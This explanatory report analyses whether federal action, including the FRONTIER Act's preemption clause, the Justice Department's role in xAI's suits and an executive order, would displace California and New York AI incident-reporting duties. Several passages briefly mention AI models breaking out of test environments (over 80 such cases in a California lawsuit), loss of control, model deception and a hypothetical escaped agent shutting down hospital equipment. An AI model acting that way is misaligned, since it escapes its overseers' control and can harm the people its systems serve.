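Courts have generally been lenient towards rules that make a business disclose plain facts about its products, such as health risks. They are stricter when a rule makes a company express an opinion or take a position on a controversial subject. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they define categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The court thought the law made companies give their views on disputed questions, not just facts.

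Most of an SB 53 report is on the safe side of this line. The date of an incident and a short description of what happened are facts, and the report stays confidential. Governments have long required similar reports about plane accidents and the side effects of medicines.

The deception category is more open to challenge, because experts could easily disagree about whether a model's deception shows a higher risk of catastrophe. The company could object that the state is making it endorse a contested theory of AI risk. The safety frameworks that both states require companies to publish are probably easier to challenge than incident reports, because companies have to explain their approach to these risks to the public.

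xAI's cases could shape how courts treat such duties. Its Colorado complaint objected to compelled disclosures about how companies reduce bias, according to Baker Botts' *xAI Sues to Enjoin Colorado’s AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date*. It has also sued over a California law that makes developers describe their training data, as Simpson (2026), in *xAI v. Bonta*, explains. A broad win for xAI there would make SB 53's public disclosures harder to defend. Confidential reports about deaths and injuries would still be easier to justify than a general duty to describe training data.

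#### Conflict with federal law

The Task Force may argue that existing federal regulations preempt a state law. No federal statute or regulation sets a general duty to report frontier AI incidents, so a developer can report to California and New York without breaking federal law.

State reporting duties could conflict with federal law in a narrower set of cases, such as when an incident exposes classified information. Federal secrecy rules would then override a state's demand for the details, but the developer could still report that an incident had occurred.

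#### An agency's power to preempt

An agency can displace state law only if Congress has given it authority over the subject. In 2024, the Supreme Court stopped requiring judges to defer to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes, so courts now decide for themselves how far that authority extends.

This is a serious obstacle for the FCC. Its main statute concerns communication by wire and radio, and a language model doesn't clearly count as either, even though people reach it over the internet. In 2019 an appeals court struck down the FCC's attempt to bar all state net neutrality rules, because the agency had given up the authority it would have needed to regulate that area itself. The FCC would be in a weaker position with AI models, over which it has never had clear authority.

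Even if the FCC adopted a valid standard, the order provides for preempting only state laws that "conflict" with it. To displace a stricter state deadline, the FCC would need to show that it meant its standard as a ceiling.

#### Conditions on federal funds

The federal government can offer states money in exchange for changes to their laws. In the 1980s, for example, Congress withheld some highway funds from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol, and the Supreme Court upheld this. But a condition must be clear when the state accepts the money, relate to the programme's purpose, and not be so harsh that the state has no real choice.

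More fundamentally, Congress holds the power to spend. Venzke told Roll Call that the government has limited room to change grant conditions on its own for programmes Congress created, such as BEAD. The 2021 statute contains no condition about AI laws, and the order limits its funding threat to what federal law allows.

The order also requires the Commerce Department to explain how differing state AI laws threaten broadband projects, apparently to show that the condition relates to the programme. That connection is hard to see for incident reporting, because a developer's duty to report a death to California has no apparent effect on laying rural broadband cable.

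Even a lawful condition would not preempt anything. The state could turn down the money and keep its law.

### What happened in Colorado

Colorado passed its AI Act, SB24-205, in May 2024. It required developers and deployers of AI systems used for important decisions, such as hiring, lending and university admissions, to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. A developer that discovered its system had caused such discrimination would have had 90 days to tell the state's attorney general. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires such reports, and the EU's equivalent duty will not apply to providers until December 2027 at the earliest.

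Colorado officials had doubts about the act long before President Trump signed his order. Governor Jared Polis expressed reservations when he signed it. In August 2025 Attorney General Phil Weiser, who would have had to enforce the act, called it "really problematic" and said it needed fixing, according to the complaint by xAI (2026). That month Polis called a special session of the legislature, partly to fix the act, but lawmakers agreed only to postpone its application from 1 February to 30 June 2026.

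The rest happened in five weeks in the spring of 2026:

- 9 April: xAI sued Weiser in federal court.
- 24 April: the Justice Department asked to join the case on xAI's side. The same afternoon, Weiser and xAI jointly told the court that he would not enforce the act for the time being.
- 14 May: Polis signed a replacement law.

Chief Judge Daniel Domenico approved both the department's request and the pause within hours, Cole reports in *Trump’s DOJ joins xAI suit against Colorado AI law*. The judge did not decide whether the act was constitutional.

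xAI brought six claims under four parts of the Constitution, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* sets out. Besides free speech and interstate commerce, it argued that the act was too vague and that it violated the right to equal protection.

The Justice Department relied only on equal protection. It objected that the act would require companies to prevent even unintentional differences in how their products affect people of different races and sexes, while exempting systems designed to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. When it announced the case, the Justice Department (2026) attacked "woke DEI ideology" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

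The department thus left out the interstate commerce and preemption arguments that the executive order had put first. Its equal protection argument would not work against SB 53 or the RAISE Act, because neither law's incident reporting depends on race or sex.

The federal campaign continued after Colorado replaced its original AI law. In July the FTC's proposed statement still used the state's "recently revised" act as its example of a law that might lead companies to deceive consumers. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) describes the original law at the centre of the dispute as already repealed.

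### Did federal pressure defeat Colorado's law?

The lawsuits led Weiser to effectively postpone enforcement by agreement, without a ruling or a vote. His promise meant that companies could ignore the June date even before the legislature acted. A state has good reasons to make such a promise when its lawmakers are likely to rewrite the act anyway, since a long case would cost money and could produce a damaging precedent.

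The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the federal government also prompted the rewrite. xAI pointed out on 9 April that nobody had introduced a bill to amend the act in that year's session. Polis signed one 35 days later, 20 days after the Justice Department intervened.

But Colorado would probably have revised the act in 2026 even without the lawsuits. The act was due to apply from 30 June and the legislature's session was due to end in the second week of May, so lawmakers who wanted to change the act before it applied had to do so by the end of the session or call another special session. Roll Call reported that a working group on the act already existed in February, and the governor and attorney general had wanted changes since at least 2025. The lawsuits may have made the legislature less willing to settle for another delay, and they strengthened critics' position in negotiations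 over the act's replacement.

Federal pressure seems to work best where a state's own leaders already doubt its AI law, which is not the case in California or New York. Governor Newsom wants to widen California's reporting duty, and Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the President signed his order. Neither state's attorney general has a reason to promise what Weiser did, so the Justice Department would have to win in court, using legal theories it chose not to use in Colorado.

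The threat of a lawsuit can still affect laws that states have not yet written. Roll Call reported that lawmakers who support the administration were more likely to take the President's order seriously. Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, found that six months after the order was signed, states were passing more AI laws, but narrower ones. Levy attributes much of that shift to governors who had vetoed or derailed broader bills because they considered them too hard on the industry. Several of the narrower laws concern how developers should prevent a catastrophe, so incident reporting has so far fared better than rules on bias.

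## What would the bills before Congress do to state reporting duties?

The leading bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), would create a national duty to report AI incidents within 72 hours and probably stop California and New York from enforcing their own reporting duties. Congress has not passed it, and it will lapse if it isn't enacted before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Representative Lori Trahan, one of its two lead authors, is rewriting it so that stronger state laws would stay in force.

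Members of Congress tried twice in 2025 to block state AI laws. The House's original version of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a tax and spending law, would have barred states for ten years from enforcing the AI laws and regulations it described (Hung, 2026). The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove the moratorium. A second attempt, in the annual defence bill that December, also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

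### The White House framework

On 20 March 2026 the White House published recommendations for a federal law, asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The recommendations would bar states from regulating how companies develop AI models but leave them some power over how people and businesses use AI. For example, a state could still punish an employer for discriminating with a recruitment tool, but could not tell the developer how to train the tool's model.

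Incident reporting could fall on either side of this line. SB 53 puts the duty on the developer, whether the model is still in testing or already released. A state could call this a response to harm, while a developer could call it regulation of development. Later bills had to settle the question in more detail.

### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. Because the draft also covered matters such as school curricula and cybersecurity, it could have gone to as many as eight House committees as a single bill. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Trahan and Obernolte split it up for this reason. They introduced the safety rules as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July.

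News reports and even participants in the debate still confuse the two texts, which differ on several important points. The table draws on the *Section-by-Section Summary* of the draft from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office and on the text of the bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

| | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must publish a safety framework | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months |
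| Outside review | Licensed auditors, twice a year | A yearly audit; the largest developers also need continuous assessment by a licensed organisation |
| Incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million a day | $1 million per violation, counted again each day |
| Supervisor | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
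| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None |
| State laws displaced | Laws that specifically target the development of AI models | "New substantive obligations" in three subject areas |
| End of the preemption | Three years after enactment | No end date |

The bill defines a frontier model by the same computing threshold as SB 53, 10²⁶ operations. Every frontier developer would have to report incidents and publish a report on each new model. "Large" developers, the group in the first row, would also have to register each year and summarise the risks of using their own models internally, normally every three months. Continuous assessment applies only to "very large" developers, which have revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over the same 36 months.

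Counting spending as well as revenue changes who is covered. A start-up that has spent $2 billion but earned only $60 million in three years would be a large developer under the bill but not under SB 53, which requires revenue of more than $500 million in a single year.

#### A broader duty than California's

The bill copies California's four kinds of critical safety incident but drops the requirement of death or injury from two of them. A developer would therefore have to report stolen model weights or a loss of control to the Under Secretary even if nobody was hurt. Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican sponsor of the bill, cited a model that had just broken out of its developer's test environment as an incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors" (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*,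 2026).

The bill does not define "loss of control", so it is unclear how serious an episode must be to require a report. If the term covers every time an agent leaves its test environment, OpenAI could have had to file dozens of reports for the more than 80 cases that California's lawsuit describes.

The bill would also impose heavier penalties. A large developer that reports an incident 30 days late risks a penalty of up to $1 million under SB 53, but would risk up to $30 million under the bill because it treats each day as a separate violation. Small frontier developers, which SB 53 exempts from penalties, would face the same maximum.

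The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. An initial order would last at most 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it. Companies that defied an order could face penalties of up to $10 million a day.

#### A gap at the start

The federal reporting duty depends on a reporting channel that the Under Secretary would have 180 days to set up. The ban on state duties has no start date, so it would apply as soon as the President signed the bill. If the President signed it on 1 March 2027, California might be unable to require incident reports from that day, while developers might have nowhere to send federal ones until 28 August. Only the duty to tell a law enforcement agency about imminent danger within 24 hours could work from the start.

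The gap could last longer if the Commerce Department missed the deadline, as it did with the list of "onerous" state laws that Executive Order 14365 required. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that campaigns for AI safeguards, raised the same problem with outside assessments in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*. The group expects the market for licensed assessors to take years to develop. Delaying preemption until the federal duties were working would solve both problems and place little burden on the industry.

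### Section 9(b), word by word

Under Section 9(b), no state or local government may "adopt or enforce" any law, regulation, order or other requirement that imposes "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in a covered subject area. Most of these words affect SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

The word "enforce" in "adopt or enforce" allows the clause to reach existing laws, which a ban on adopting laws alone would leave untouched. California would not have to repeal SB 53, but its attorney general could no longer seek penalties under the parts the clause covers.

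The clause's phrase "law, regulation, order, or other requirement" includes rules written by state agencies, so New York's new office in the Department of Financial Services could not avoid the clause by demanding incident details through a regulation.

The bill does not define "substantive" either. A duty to send New York a report is surely substantive. A requirement to send the state a copy of a report already filed with the federal government is closer to paperwork, and a state could argue that it survives preemption.

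The definition of "artificial intelligence developers" covers anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model, however small. The preemption is therefore wider than the federal duties, which start at 10²⁶ operations. A state could not require catastrophic-risk reports from a company below that threshold, even though it would have no federal duty to report.

The **covered subject areas** are transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. Incident reporting includes a developer's reports to any government body about "safety or security incidents involving an AI model". The word "frontier" appears in the clause's heading but not in its text, which also doesn't limit these incidents to catastrophic ones. A state law requiring the developer of a diagnostic tool to report patient injuries could therefore be covered. The wording supports ARI's fear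 that the clause will extend to ordinary harms to patients and consumers.

#### Does "new" spare laws already in force?

Whether SB 53 and the RAISE Act survive could depend on what "new" means. On one reading, a state requirement is new only if it takes effect after the federal law passes. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026 and the RAISE Act starts on 1 January 2027, so neither would count as new if the federal law passed later in 2027. The clause would then leave existing state requirements in place but block additions to them. California could keep its 15-day deadline but could not extend reporting to the wider range of loss-of-control incidents that Governor Newsom's agencies have proposed. New York could keep its 72-hour deadline, but its new office could not add to what developers must report.

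Under the other reading, "new" means additional to what federal law requires. A duty to report to California as well as the federal government would then be new no matter when California enacted it, and both states' reporting duties would be preempted.

The sponsors clearly intended the second result. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the bill describes the clause as "aimed at" laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315. The word "enforce" also supports this reading, since it would add little if the clause covered only laws that states were already forbidden to adopt.

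The first reading is still a serious one, because it gives "new" its ordinary meaning and a sponsor's summary is not part of the law. When in doubt, courts used to presume that state law survived, but in 2016 the Supreme Court declined to apply that presumption to a statute with an express preemption clause. The second reading seems slightly more likely to win, but a developer that stopped reporting to California before a court ruled would be taking a risk. The bill is meant to give companies certainty but does not define "new", and a one-sentence definition would remove the problem.

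### What would happen to each state duty?

The table assumes that "new" includes duties already in force.

| Duty in SB 53, the RAISE Act or both | Effect of Section 9(b) | Federal counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days (California) or 72 hours (New York) | Falls | 72 hours, to the Under Secretary |
| Warn an authority of imminent danger within 24 hours | Falls | 24 hours, to law enforcement |
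| Send the state summaries of risk from internal use | Falls | Every three months, or on an agreed schedule |
| Publish a safety framework | Falls | Within a year of enactment |
| Follow the published framework | Unclear | Yes |
| File an ownership and contact statement (New York) | Probably falls | Renewed every year |
| Protect employees who report dangers (California) | Survives | None |

It is unclear whether SB 53's duty to follow a framework would survive, because the transparency area covers only the disclosure of information. California could argue that following a framework is not disclosure. A developer would answer that the duty refers to the framework SB 53 requires it to publish, and that the publication requirement would be preempted.

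The auditing area probably covers New York's ownership statement, even though the statement contains nothing about catastrophic risk. That area includes any "registration" that a state requires in connection with developing or releasing a model, if the requirement relates to reducing such risks.

California would lose SB 53 but could help enforce a stricter federal law. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the federal incident reports and to sue developers that break the reporting rules. California's attorney general could then seek daily penalties over incidents that SB 53 does not cover.

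A state attorney general cannot sue a company over a violation while the US Attorney General is suing it over the same violation, and a federal case pauses a state case filed earlier. If the federal government settled its case cheaply, the state could be left with nothing. The opt-in depends on rules that the Under Secretary "may" write, with no deadline, so an administration that disliked state enforcement could delay it by not writing the rules.

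### What could states still do?

The savings clauses in Section 9(c) would let states keep applying general laws that do not target AI developers, so California's lawsuit against OpenAI under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws could mostly continue. But if the preemption clause displaced SB 53's reporting duty, California could no longer use a breach of that duty to show that OpenAI's conduct was unlawful.

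States could also regulate organisations that use AI, as long as they put no obligations on developers concerning how they develop, train, test or release models. For example, New York could require a hospital to report that an escaped agent had shut down its equipment, but it could not require the agent's developer to report it. States would learn about some incidents from the victims, but not about near misses or stolen weights, which usually only the developer knows about.

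Two other clauses protect rules on harm to children and on what state governments buy. Under the purchasing clause, California might buy AI systems only from companies that agree to report incidents to it, and a large developer might well accept that condition to keep the state as a customer.

Oddly, the bill doesn't expressly stop states from imposing measures more intrusive than reporting requirements. The baseline safety standards and emergency shutdown power that Newsom's agencies have proposed don't clearly count as disclosure, auditing or incident reporting. Developers would probably argue that a state shutdown power conflicts with the federal system of emergency orders, and they might win, but they would have to rely on implied preemption.

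The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause is narrower than the June draft's in other respects. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), the June draft would have preempted California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. The FRONTIER Act covers information about training only if it relates to catastrophic risk, so AB 2013 would probably survive.

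### What happens when the preemption or the federal duties end?

In the June draft, only the preemption would have expired after three years. The federal duties would have continued, and states could have enforced their own laws again alongside them. SB 53 would have taken effect again without a new vote. Trahan's office said the time limit would force Congress to "remain engaged".

The FRONTIER Act has no such limit, so states would remain preempted until Congress changed the law. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that at a panel on 1 December, the Utah state representative Doug Fiefia criticised a three-year preemption provision in the bill, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI". That provision was in the draft, not the bill, but his objection applies with more force to the bill because its preemption has no end date.

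The federal duties have no expiry date either, but they could come to cover fewer developers. The Under Secretary may raise but not lower the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending. A developer no longer covered by the federal rules would not return to the state ones, because the preemption in Section 9(b) covers AI developers of every size. If a later Congress repealed the reporting duty and left Section 9 in place, developers would owe no incident report of this kind to any American authority. A clause making the preemption depend on an active federal duty would prevent this.

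### Trahan's floor

On 19 November 2026 Trahan released a new section-by-section summary that changes Section 9(b) to floor preemption, which would override only state laws less protective than the federal one. She has not released the full text. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit rules for recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

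A federal floor is easy to apply when state and federal laws differ only in their deadlines, but difficult when each is stricter in a different way. If a state required reports within 24 hours, but only of deaths, its law would set a shorter deadline than the FRONTIER Act but cover far fewer incidents. A court comparing whole laws might strike down the state law as weaker, while a court comparing one provision at a time might keep only the 24-hour deadline for deaths.

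People will sometimes disagree about whether a rule protects the public. For example, a state could require developers to publish every incident within a day. Residents would learn about dangers sooner, but attackers would also learn about weaknesses the company had not yet fixed.

Somebody also has to decide which state laws are weaker, and Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) leaves open who that would be. If courts decide, developers could wait years for rulings that differ across the country. If the Commerce Department decides, an administration opposed to state AI laws could declare most of them weaker. Federal health privacy rules already spare state laws that are "more stringent", and they need a detailed definition of that phrase to make the comparison. Trahan's text will need a similar definition.

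Measured against the July bill's requirements, the incident duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act might fall short of a federal floor. California's deadline is longer, and both states cover some incidents only if someone is killed or injured, a condition the July bill would not impose. New York's deadline matches the federal one, and the summary as reported leaves unclear what would happen to an equally strict state rule. Both states could argue that a second report, to an authority that answers to their own voters, is itself extra protection. They could also amend their laws to exceed the federal minimum, which a floor would allow but the July bill would not.

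### The arguments for and against preemption

Technology companies mainly object that rules differ from state to state. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), told the December panel that some state online safety laws require age checks while restricting the personal data needed for them. He also warned that smaller firms might leave states where compliance becomes too hard. CCIA's chief economist estimated in November 2025 that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through higher tax revenue from faster AI adoption.

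These arguments are much weaker for incident reporting than for AI laws in general. The $600 billion figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions and covers state AI laws of all kinds. SB 53 and the RAISE Act affect few companies, and the incident reports they require are short. The burden would grow if 20 states each defined an incident differently. Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom said in May that preemption gets harder the longer Congress waits (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands*, 2026).

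The bill's sponsors argue more persuasively that these risks cross state borders. A stolen model can do damage anywhere, and one well-staffed federal office could compare incidents from every developer. This is a strong case for a federal duty, but it doesn't follow that states must stop receiving reports.

State legislators want to keep the power to respond to new dangers while Congress is slow to act. On 16 June, 203 of them from 42 states signed a letter against the draft's three-year freeze. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that they predicted the industry would "weaponize such a provision in court". The uncertainty over what "new" and "substantive" mean suggests they were right to worry about litigation. Fiefia, who signed the letter, accepts that the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines. But he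 plans to reintroduce his Utah bill on safety plans and incident reports, and Section 9(b) would block the core of that bill.

In May 2025, 40 state attorneys general from both parties asked Congress to drop the moratorium, arguing that it would remove state protections without adding federal ones. The FRONTIER Act largely addresses this concern for frontier developers, apart from the gap at the start, but not for the smaller developers that its preemption also covers.

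Alan Butler, director of EPIC, the privacy group that opposed the FTC's policy statement, told the panel that Congress should identify the strongest state protections and match them in a federal law. He argued that if the federal law were strong enough, ordinary conflict preemption could deal with the few state rules that contradict it. This would avoid the "more protective" test, but developers would still report to several governments, which the industry wants to end.

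In November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a federal law that would go well beyond reporting. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the labs, and let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Evaluators inside a lab could notice incidents that the developer had missed or preferred not to report. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company would be shaping the rules to suit itself. Large labs can bear the costs of compliance more easily than new competitors, but the plan would also slow Anthropic down, and Sacks's objection does not address whether the measures would work.

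### The defence bill and the new Congress

Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a House vote on a combined AI package in December. By the start of December he and Trahan no longer agreed on the text, so a vote on the bill before this Congress ends looks very unlikely.

The annual defence bill is the most plausible way left to pass preemption this year, since Congress nearly always passes one and members often attach unrelated measures to it. Lau and colleagues report no attempt to add preemption to the 2027 bill, and the AI proposals they describe for it concern exports of advanced chips to China. Negotiators could still insert a preemption clause late in the process. But the bill normally needs 60 votes in the Senate, and Democrats have little reason to accept a ban on state laws weeks before they take control of both chambers.

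The November elections gave Democrats at least 259 of the 435 House seats, against 173 for Republicans, and a Senate majority of 56 to 44. From January, Democrats will decide which AI bills reach a vote. That makes a broad moratorium unlikely and improves the chances of Trahan's floor, though her party has not settled on a plan. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker, has not ruled out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against it to protect their own powers.

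Democrats cannot pass a federal floor, which would let states keep stricter laws, on their own either. They are four votes short of the 60 needed to overcome a Senate filibuster and well short of the two-thirds needed in each chamber to override a veto. President Trump wants a light national standard that displaces state laws, so he may refuse to sign a bill that preserves the strictest of them. A compromise could pair a strong federal reporting duty with limited preemption, since disclosure and outside auditing already have some support from both large developers and safety groups, according to Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley.

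State legislatures may act before Congress does. Democrats won full control of the government in six more states and now hold 30 governorships. Each new reporting law would strengthen the industry's complaint about a patchwork of state rules and add to the state laws that Congress could displace.
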